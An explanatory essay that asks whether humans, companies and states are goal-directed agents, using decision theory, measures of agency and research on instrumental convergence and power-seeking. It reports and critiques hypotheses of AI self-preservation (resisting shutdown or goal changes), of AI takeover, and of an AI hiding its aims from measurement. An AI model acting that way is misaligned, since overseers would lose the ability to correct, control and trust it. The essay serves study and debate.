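# Are humans, organisations and states goal-directed agents? What their pursuit of wealth and power shows

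## What would make a person, a company or a state a goal-directed agent?

A goal-directed agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by assuming that it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome and changes its means when circumstances change. People routinely describe one another this way. Economists often model companies as pursuing profit, and many scholars of international relations model states as pursuing security or power. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken the idea furthest. Their stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent that values only the number of paperclips in the future world and gives up everything else for more of them.

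In an online exchange about AI risk, one participant claimed that people act as goal-directed agents in the respects that make them formidable. On this view, people tend to gain power steadily if they care only about gathering resources, have no self-destructive vices and hold no other values they would refuse to sacrifice. The participant also claimed that people who stick to a long-term goal tend to reach it, unlike those who switch passions every day. The participant offered no data and admitted that they still needed to review the literature.

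Another participant replied that the observation, even if true, does not make humans, or the companies and countries they build, paperclip maximisers. Very few people try to own as much as possible when they die. And people who care only about resources do not obviously own much more than people who care a fair amount but have other interests. Data could settle who is right about the rich, but not the part of the disagreement that comes from the two participants using "agent" in different senses.

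### Utility and expected utility

In the everyday sense, a goal is an outcome that someone tries to bring about. Decision theorists use a more exact concept, the utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For example, an engineer might be deciding whether to leave her job and start a company. She assigns a utility of 50 to keeping the job, 100 to a company that succeeds and 20 to one that fails. If she thinks the chance of success is 30%, starting the company has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, so she stays. At 40% it is 52, so she leaves. Her choice changes at 37.5%, where both options have an expected utility of 50.

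The numbers are a compact description of the agent's choices, not amounts of money or happiness. With N possible outcomes there are N(N−1)/2 pairs to choose between, but if the choices are consistent, a single ranking of the N outcomes reproduces them all. Gambles are harder to summarise, because there are infinitely many ways to spread probability over even three outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one number per outcome is still enough to describe an agent's preferences among gambles, provided those preferences satisfy a few axioms. The description can be accurate even if the numbers aren't stored in the engineer's head or recorded in the minutes of a company's board.

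### The money pump

One reason to make consistent choices is that inconsistent ones can cost money. Suppose a traveller prefers Lisbon to Madrid, Madrid to Rome, and Rome to Lisbon, each time strongly enough to pay a euro for the better ticket. She holds a ticket to Rome. A dealer offers her Madrid in exchange for her ticket and one euro, and she accepts. He then offers Lisbon on the same terms, and then Rome. After three trades, all of which she welcomed, she has a ticket to Rome again and is three euros poorer. The dealer can repeat the trades until she runs out of money, which philosophers call a money pump.

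Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of preferences. Coherence arguments generalise from cases like the traveller's. In the version Bales discusses in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that ends in a sure loss. A highly capable AI would avoid sure losses, so it should behave as if it maximised expected utility. According to a widely discussed critique by EJT, many writers add that such agents will probably look goal-directed, will want power and resources as means to other goals, and will resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

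That critique, *there are no coherence theorems*, disputes the first step of the argument. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly show an agent must either fit expected-utility maximisation or be liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that another available strategy beats. EJT maintains that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, derives a utility function from a set of axioms and contains nothing about losing money. One commenter thought this critique plainly wrong, arguing that the theorems do exist and apply to agents that act with a certain kind of coherence, and that a critic would need a better case against the axiom of completeness.

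Completeness requires that an agent can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. People, at least, seem more likely to fail this requirement than the others. A woman might be unable to rank a career as a judge against a career as a cellist. If she were indifferent, an extra £1,000 on the judge's salary would decide the matter, but it does not. A dealer could try to get her to swap the better-paid judgeship for the orchestra, and then the orchestra for the ordinary judgeship, leaving her £1,000 worse off. She can avoid this without a utility function by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related criticism that utility representations neglect the possibility that some human values have no common measure. Governments may also lack a common measure for a border province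 and a percentage point of economic growth.

The traveller judged each swap to be an improvement worth at least a euro, so it is not obvious why she should change her preferences because of the three euros she paid and ignore the three improvements. Most people would still find her absurd, which suggests that they are assuming something about what she really cares about.

### Why a rock counts as a maximiser

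A worse difficulty in testing whether people or states maximise expected utility is that every system, even a rock lying in a field, maximises some utility function. Let h stand for all that has happened so far and a for an action. Define U(h, a) = 1 if the system in fact does a after h, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the system does, it scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could score more.

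Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, built an argument on this triviality, which *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not imply that a system is goal-directed. The same reasoning appears in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rate that history above every other.

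The traveller can use this to defend her choices. Perhaps she sees "Rome after a tour of the ticket market" as a different outcome from "Rome straight away", and values it three euros more. Her purchases alone cannot show that this is false. One could ask her whether she really draws the distinction, but a rock cannot answer, and it is unclear whose answer would count for a state.

Shah's critics mostly accept his logic. The *Comment* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that pressure towards coherence still changes what a system does. This is plausible because real agents have had to survive. An animal that liked running in circles would starve, and a company that kept spending cash on trades that left it where it started would go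 bankrupt. The strange preferences that make the traveller coherent in theory should therefore be rare in practice.

I think that is a good reply, but it adds the premise that something has shaped the system to care about results. That premise doesn't follow from consistency alone, and whether it holds for a particular ministry or heir is a question of fact.

### Outcomes and conduct

The participant who denied that people resemble paperclip maximisers used the term narrowly because of the rock example. In this usage, a paperclip-style agent is a utility maximiser whose utility depends only on how matter is arranged at a specific future time T, so U = u(s_T), where s_T is the state of the world at T. A miser who cared only about the size of his estate at death would come close, as would a government that judged every policy by the territory it would hold in 2100.

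The restriction blocks the trick with U(h, a) because an agent's behaviour along the way no longer counts towards its utility. It does not quite rule out the rock as an agent, since one could still describe it as wanting a rock to be in this field at noon. To rule it out, an observer has to know what the system would do if things went differently. For example, a rock rolled downhill would stay there, whereas a shepherd would walk back up.

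In the same exchange, Jeremy Gillen agreed that coherence arguments assume goals about the future, but thought these goals need not concern a single moment. They can concern several future moments, or a total over a period, such as U = u(s_1) + u(s_2) + … + u(s_T). This seems right, and it matters for organisations. A company that wants a high dividend every year, or a state that wants to survive through every year of the century, is not aiming at a single date, but it can still plan and give up something now for more later. On Gillen's account, the argument starts to fail only when an agent has stronger preferences about its immediate actions than about everything that follows from them. Even such an agent may be worth modelling as coherent when its long-term goals determine its behaviour.

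People commonly have preferences about their own actions. Many will not lie even when a lie would serve their ends and nobody would find out. This differs from wanting a world with few lies, which is a preference about outcomes. Someone with only that preference would tell one lie to prevent five, but someone who objects to lying herself might refuse. Similarly, people who are disgusted by picking up insects are often happy for somebody else to do it.

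Organisations can have preferences of this kind too. A trading firm might care only about profit, while a rival copies each of its legal trades and makes no trade when the original is illegal. The rival also maximises a utility function, which assigns 1 to doing exactly this and 0 to anything else. It is as skilful as the first firm when the trades are legal. Its utility depends on its actions as well as their results, so it is not a paperclip maximiser in the narrow sense.

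Scruples like these need not hinder an agent much. Refusing to commit murder rarely keeps anyone from getting rich, and a person who wants to be rich gains little by working out the exact sum for which she would do it. Scruples may even help, since an agent known to stop at nothing will have trouble finding partners. But an agent with rules of conduct and no concern for results would be close to useless, because concern for results is what makes an agent look for another method when the first one fails.

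### Four claims

Someone who calls a company or a state an agent may be making any of four claims, each bolder than the one before:

1. It has goals.
2. It is coherent.
3. It seeks power.
4. It maximises one thing at any cost.

A chain of bakeries has goals if it tries to stay open and finds a new supplier when the price of flour goes up. It needs little more than a tendency to adopt suitable means to its ends, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* defines its subject. The chain can have this tendency even if its branches work against each other.

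A company's choices are incoherent if they don't fit one set of preferences. For example, head office might close one branch to save £10,000 and spend £50,000 to keep an identical branch open, with no difference between them that anybody there cares about. Coherence comes in degrees and can change, so a claim that a company is coherent should specify how coherent it is and when. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes two hypotheses about AI: that the first general AI will behave as if it maximises some utility function, and that AI will do so more and more as its abilities grow well beyond the human level. Claims about firms and governments can be ambiguous in the same way. "States are rational" may mean that they are rational now, or only that experience tends to make them more rational.

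Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever one turns out to want. The bakery chain seeks power if it builds up cash, land and political allies beyond what its present plans require. People usually expect agents to seek power because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. But in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to support predictions that AI will seek power.

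Coherence and power-seeking can also occur separately. A politician with five incompatible ambitions may want high office for the sake of all five. The two pursuits also tend to involve different activities. Someone seeking power will typically earn money, befriend influential people and take useful courses, whereas someone seeking coherence might go on a long walk and think about what she has wanted all along.

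The boldest claim is that a person, company or state maximises a single quantity, as the paperclip maximiser does. For this to be true of the chain, it would have to care only about, say, its cash balance in 2050, and sell every oven as soon as doing so added a pound to that balance. Determination alone would not make it a maximiser. Participants in the exchange disagreed about what the all-out pursuit of a goal involves, and one of them took it to include a readiness to break conventions and make bystanders worse off. Gillen replied that this depends on the goal, since an agent that cares a great deal about bystanders can pursue its aims as hard as any other. Gillen's usage seems better. If single-minded people do steadily gain power, that shows that some people have goals and seek power, but not whether any of them would give up everything else for a little more.

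## How can an observer tell whether a system is pursuing a goal?

Even the weakest of these claims, that a system has goals, is hard to check, because some utility function fits whatever a rock or a ministry does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical test that compares two ways of predicting a system. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts it from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what suits its beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a system counts as an agent when the intentional stance gives better predictions. For example, an observer can predict that a neighbour who wants to catch the 8.30 train will leave home at about 8.10, and will take the bus if the trains are on strike, but nobody could work that out from her neurons.

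*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's cases. Newton's laws directly give the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. For a game-playing computer, such as the neural network that picked moves for the go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. The network can play well without searching through future moves, so the intentional stance can be useful even for a system that does not plan ahead.

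### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by a goal and a tendency to choose the best action for that goal, with occasional mistakes. The observer starts with even odds, watches the system, and works out how probable its behaviour would be on each hypothesis:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

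Each hypothesis is an average over many candidates, such as agents with different goals and error rates. In the most general version, a candidate that takes ℓ bits to describe starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ. A utility function that rewards a rock for doing exactly what it does therefore gets little weight, because describing it takes about as many bits as listing the rock's behaviour.

To test this, they moved a triangle around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The candidate devices reacted only to their own last move and whatever was directly in front of them. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability of the triangle's moves under each hypothesis, so a lower score means a better prediction.

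| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

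When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the gap of 6.85 points meant odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. On the roundabout route, the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the result still favoured an agent. A system can therefore pursue a goal quite inefficiently and still be identified as an agent.

The triangle that switched goals counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, its agent score was 92.1, worse than its device score. An observer who assumed that people have one goal for life would have the same problem with someone who gives up law for medicine at 40. The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. A jogger doing laps of a park would look like a device to an observer who considered only one possible goal, reaching a balloon.

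### Changing the consequences

Past behaviour can also mislead because a system may produce a good result by accident. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, so that it stops the water as well as any agent could. If the pipe were wider, a plumber would fetch something bigger, but the rock would not adapt. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition under the name "functional agency", since it concerns what a system does and not what, if anything, it experiences.

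The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is a 90% chance that cheese is in the right-hand square and a 10% chance that it is in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it chooses left, the chance is 30%. An experimenter can swap the odds for the two squares, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. Either change alone makes left the better choice, but both together make right better again. A mouse that adjusts its choice to these changes, once it has had enough trials to notice them, is pursuing the cheese.

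Experiments like these can also separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse has to press a lever to release the cheese. If the experimenter disconnects the lever from the cheese, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adapting to changes in how the lever works. One could likewise ask whether the managers of a company that hoards cash would still adapt to changes in how the cash comes in if it could no longer buy anything.

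A thermostat fails the test because it does not respond to a change in what its own action does. If somebody rewired its heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room got cold, making the room colder. Its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Most AI systems that learn by trial and error are likewise agents on this definition when considered together with their training process, but the finished system, which no longer learns, generally is not.

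A firm passes the test for pursuing profit if it changes its price when it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A tax change could also serve as a test, but only if it changes the most profitable price. Suppose a firm has costs of £20 a unit and sells 100 − p units at a price of £p. Its profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), which is highest at a price of £60, where the firm makes £1,600. If the government takes 20% of the profit, the firm keeps £1,280 at that price and less at any other, so a firm that cares only about profit will keep its price at £60. Its lack of response is not evidence that it is indifferent to profit. A tax of £10 per unit is a better test because it raises the most profitable price to £65, where the firm would make £1,225 after tax, compared with £1,200 at £60. A firm pursuing profit should therefore raise its price.

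A higher price is not conclusive either. A firm that always charges three times its costs would raise its price from £60 to £90 and lose three-quarters of its sales. It reacts to costs as the thermostat reacts to temperature. Whether the firm as a whole is an agent would then depend on whether anybody there would change the formula after seeing the sales figures.

A system can respond to a change only if it knows about it, so a government that carries on as before may still have a goal but be unaware of the change. Observers can't alter a state's circumstances to test it, so they have to wait for something to change, such as a trade route or the strength of a rival. Shared goals cause a different problem. When a person and a robot assistant have the same utility function, the algorithm that Kenton and colleagues propose wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It might do the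 same with two business partners who wanted exactly the same thing.

### Scoring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, but many systems seem to pursue a goal to some degree. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

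MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. For example, a mouse that can see some cheese might go towards it 80% of the time and the other way 20% of the time. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, and the natural logarithm of one half is −0.69. To predict the mouse's behaviour from the hypothesis that it wants cheese, they consider every level of success it could have, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. The best of these predictions gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8, and its average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness is the improvement, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the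 cheese would score 0.69, and one that wandered at random would score 0.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because that is just as unlikely to be an accident. No system can score above zero for a goal it cannot affect. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options in each, since a longer record can contain more evidence. The raw score of a multinational that made thousands of decisions is therefore not comparable with that of a shopper who made ten.

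Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it than reaching a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues had a simulated agent cross a windy grid beside a cliff to reach target regions of different lengths. The agent always behaved optimally, but its score for the official goal fell from 37.8 with the shortest region to 18.9 with the longest. When an algorithm searched for whichever goal fitted best, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent kept heading for the nearest squares and the goal of reaching just those squares fitted its behaviour well. Similarly, a government that avoids invasion when none of its neighbours has an army gives little evidence that it cares about security.

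The scores also depend on which outcomes the observer considers. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, anything that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score, so the rock again counts as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer leave those actions out. But an observer who leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing may give it a misleadingly low score.

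Their measure cannot always distinguish means from ends. They prove that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system will score at least as high for pursuing the intermediate outcome as for pursuing the final one. For example, if a family saves money solely to buy a house, and its saving affects the purchase only through its bank balance, it will score at least as high for increasing the balance as for buying the house. A system that accumulates wealth may therefore want it only as a means to something else.

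Two goals can also predict the same behaviour until circumstances change. An official who attends every meeting may want to serve the public or to be promoted, and an observer can't tell which from the attendance record while promotions depend on attendance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might solve this problem, but leave that to future work.

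### Where to draw the boundary

All three methods require the observer to make choices before measuring anything. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a common account of agency, in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer can judge whether a system meets each condition only relative to a frame, meaning a set of prior commitments.

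Whether a system seems to pursue a goal depends partly on the observer's choices, most clearly the choice of where to draw the system's boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the world. A company's boundary is at least as vague, since it could include contractors and subsidiaries, and "France" might mean a cabinet, a civil service or 68 million people. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes, a point Kenton and colleagues make about their own method. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have that as its goal, unless the observer has a principle for ruling it out. And a system that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the system has to change the rule it follows.

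The argument is philosophical and not a formal proof, but the dependence on a frame of reference seems hard to deny. It is less damaging than it sounds, because speed depends on a frame too, and two people who agree on the frame can still measure a train's speed incorrectly. Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is more contentious. They also mention that observers could choose frames by how well they predict or explain, and by that standard some frames are better than others. One could describe a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock, but this would not help anyone predict where it will be tomorrow.

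### Do smarter systems look more coherent?

A system can have a goal and still pursue it erratically. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, whereas people who worry about paperclip maximisers often expect erratic behaviour to fade as intelligence grows. He tested his proposal by surveying acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning.

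Four people listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and models taken separately, the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. Comparisons between these categories are less reliable, because at least one rater put every organisation above every individual in intelligence, on the grounds that organisations consist of people.

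The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein had phrased the coherence question in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. The answers can differ for the same entity. A good parent has dozens of aims, compared with a thermostat's one, but those aims may be consistent with each other. A man who keeps joining gyms and giving up after a week undermines himself even if he has few goals. Some raters may have penalised complicated aims while others penalised self-sabotage.

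Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and thought its results suggestive rather than definitive. He said a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and only seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions. He suggested that a better measure for organisations would be the share of their money, time or staff that goes to activities with no direct link to their mission. That measure would still require difficult decisions, such as whether a charity's fundraising counts as part of its mission.

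### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a study that replaced opinions with measurements, at least for AI. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks repeatedly and split their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. In this study, incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an incoherence of 0, because its error is always the same. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has an incoherence of 1. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

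In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. They also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step optimisation procedure. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were. Larger language models made more coherent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks size either made no difference or made the errors less coherent. Among the models trained to imitate an optimiser, the larger ones reduced their bias much faster than their variance.

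The "Hot Mess" paper took this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. A critical response, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, accepts that the paper could have reported a result about task length but rejects the wider conclusion. It points out that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition, because it does the same thing every time. A model that almost never made a mistake could be extremely incoherent if its few errors varied. The variance share describes the mix of a system's errors but not their number, so neither a low nor a high value is much evidence of danger or safety.

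Commenters also objected that the finding about long tasks may be almost inevitable, because harder tasks cause anyone to make more slips but have no particular reason to increase devotion to a wrong goal. They added that variation can be deliberate. A poker player who bluffs at random intervals is harder to beat than one who never varies, but could count as incoherent.

One commenter defended the paper, saying that rocks are irrelevant because the question is what happens as systems become very capable. The commenter argued that a capable system with the wrong goal would know what served that goal and should fail in the same way each time, so scattered failures are some evidence against its having such a goal. The critic was not persuaded, because a system that hid its aims might look harmless and erratic while anyone was measuring it. Someone replying for the research team conceded that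 the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. That property is much narrower than fitting one stable set of preferences. Measuring it also requires a known right answer, and nobody has one for a state's foreign policy, such as Brazil's.

Coherence may matter less than influence. According to the critique, coherence as the raters in the 2023 survey understood it had no connection with the ability to harm others. One commenter imagined a young civilisation of orcas, which would be far safer living next to a nematode worm than next to human beings, even if the worm is more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this in his original post, suggesting that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies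 coherently. On that estimate, a ministry of 10,000 officials who waste half their time on internal quarrels gets as much done as a perfectly united one of 5,000.

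## Does having a goal imply seeking power?

An observer who knows that a ministry wants cleaner rivers might expect it to want a bigger budget too, because it could spend the money on treating sewage. A ministry of defence or culture would find money just as useful. The thesis of instrumental convergence extends this expectation to all kinds of agents. If it is true, an observer can predict some of what an agent will do without knowing what it ultimately wants.

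The thesis comes from writing about AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies they will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro also thought that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification. For example, a machine that makes paperclips will make fewer if someone destroys it or gives it a different goal, and more if it has more steel. Not everyone accepts the whole list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, for instance, argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

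In an often-quoted 2012 formulation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Neither he nor Omohundro said much about power as such. But Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that many of the things they listed, such as survival, money and information, are forms of power because they increase what an agent can do.

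### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made these ideas exact enough to prove something. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward at each step that depends on the state it is in. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. To measure how much power an agent has in state s, they work out the most it could achieve from there under each of many possible goals, and take the average:

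Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward the agent would get under a given goal if it acted perfectly from s onwards. R(s) is the immediate reward for being in s, which is subtracted because the agent has no control over where it already is. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the agent has to wait. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

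Suppose a school-leaver can join the family firm for life or go to university, which leads to any one of three other lifelong careers. The value of each of the four careers to her is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she joins the firm, her career is worth 1/2 on average. At university she can still pick the best of three careers, which is worth 3/4 on average. University therefore gives her more power, however patient she is.

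The definition assumes that agents act perfectly, which can give odd results. A perfect agent would always buy the winning lottery ticket, but ordinary buyers don't have that power because they can't tell which ticket will win. Turner and colleagues use the lottery to introduce a second version, based on the best plan the agent knows about. Under that version, a person gains power by learning, and a rich company may have little power if nobody there knows what to do with the money.

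### What the theorem proves

An option that gives more power on average can still be the wrong choice for a particular goal. In the example, university is best for 3/4 of goals, because each of the four careers is equally likely to be the best one and university leads to three of them. This holds whenever the four values come independently from the same distribution and ties are impossible, even if good careers are rare. (University's power is also 3/4, but only because the values are uniform.)

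Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't require goals to be random. If a goal gives the four careers values of 9, 5, 4 and 2, there are 24 ways to shuffle those values among the careers. The firm gets the 9 in six of them, and a career that requires university gets it in the other 18. In general, one branch of an agent's future contains a copy of another if the states can be relabelled so that every option in the second branch is also in the first. If so, and if the agent can reach each branch only by choosing it now, at least as many reshuffled versions of any goal favour the first branch as favour the second.

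A related result applies to agents that aim for a high average reward in the long run. Most reshuffled versions of any goal lead such an agent to avoid getting permanently stuck in any one state, and being switched off usually means getting stuck in this way. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Under most possible goals, the player therefore does better by staying alive, although few of those goals resemble the game's usual score.

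In some environments, most goals are better served by a move that gives less power. Turner and colleagues describe one in which the move that gives more power is best for only a third of goals. Similarly, suppose a general degree keeps three careers open, while an apprenticeship leads more quickly to two of them. The degree gives more power, but it is a slower route for anyone whose best career is one of those two.

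Turner and colleagues say their results apply only to agents that act optimally in finite environments, and so do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extended the theorems to many imperfect ways of making decisions and found that power-seeking becomes more common as the amount of power at stake increases. He also predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

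### What power costs

So far university has been free. Suppose instead that it costs c, measured on the same scale as the careers. It is now the better choice only if the best of its three careers beats the family firm by more than c. If that career has value m, the chance that the firm is worth less than m − c is simply m − c, provided m is greater than c. The best of three uniform numbers has density 3m², so the share of goals that favour university is

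∫ (m − c) × 3m² dm, taken from m = c to m = 1, which equals 3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

The share falls from 75% when university is free to 55% when the cost c is 0.2, 27% when it is 0.5 and 5% when it is 0.8. It drops below half once the cost exceeds about a quarter of the difference in value between the worst and best possible careers.

Adding more careers does not help much if the cost of university, c, is high. With n careers to choose from after university, the share of goals for which university is worthwhile is n/(n + 1) − c + cⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which approaches 1 − c as n grows. If c = 0.9, even an unlimited choice of careers would make university worthwhile for only a tenth of goals.

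In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that taking over the universe is a poor way to find romance. Controlling the universe would help with almost any goal, but gaining control would take so much effort and so many resources that it isn't worth considering for nearly all human goals. Someone who expects ordinary dating to get him 60% of the way to the best romance imaginable can gain at most the other 40% by conquering the universe, and he would have to give up far more than that to do it.

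Grace accepts that world conquest would probably be easier for an advanced AI than for her, but says someone would have to show that it is easy enough to go from a laughable plan to the obvious one. That seems right, and it applies equally to a billionaire or a large state. Having more options than others does not show that getting still more is worth what it would take.

How much time an agent has also matters, because power usually has to be acquired before it can be used. Grace points out that someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game she is playing should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Similarly, suppose university's only drawback is one year without any reward. Over T years, the school-leaver's average total reward is T/2 at the firm and 3(T − 1)/4 if she goes to university, so university is better on average only if she cares about more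 than three years.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any price

Bostrom's formulation moves from what would be useful to agents to what they will do. Thorstad separates these claims and adds a third, which he thinks predictions of an AI catastrophe need:

- Goal Realization: several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
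- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization is true of money in his case. A mild form of Goal Pursuit is also true, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he says he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and although he might occasionally bend these scruples, he would not abandon them for a large gain. Few people rob banks, and even fewer seek control over all of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would find ruling the world unappealing.

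In the university example, one could count the harm to Thorstad's other values as part of the cost c. This would not work for someone who refuses to steal whatever the gain, because no value of c represents an absolute refusal. Tarsney suggests that such preferences might not matter much when an observer knows nothing about an agent, since an aversion to seeking power would then be no more likely than a taste for it. People are different because an observer knows that most of them grew up among parents and neighbours who disapproved of robbery.

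Thorstad raises a similar objection to Turner and colleagues' theorem. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and gives these outcomes values of 1 and −100. Swapping the values produces someone who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become that person. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of reshuffling his values among the outcomes would favour a crime, but the extra options would hardly make him more likely to commit one. Agents get their values from particular causes, such as upbringing or training, which may favour some values over others. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that AI designers usually try to specify good goals, but add that this may be hard to do.

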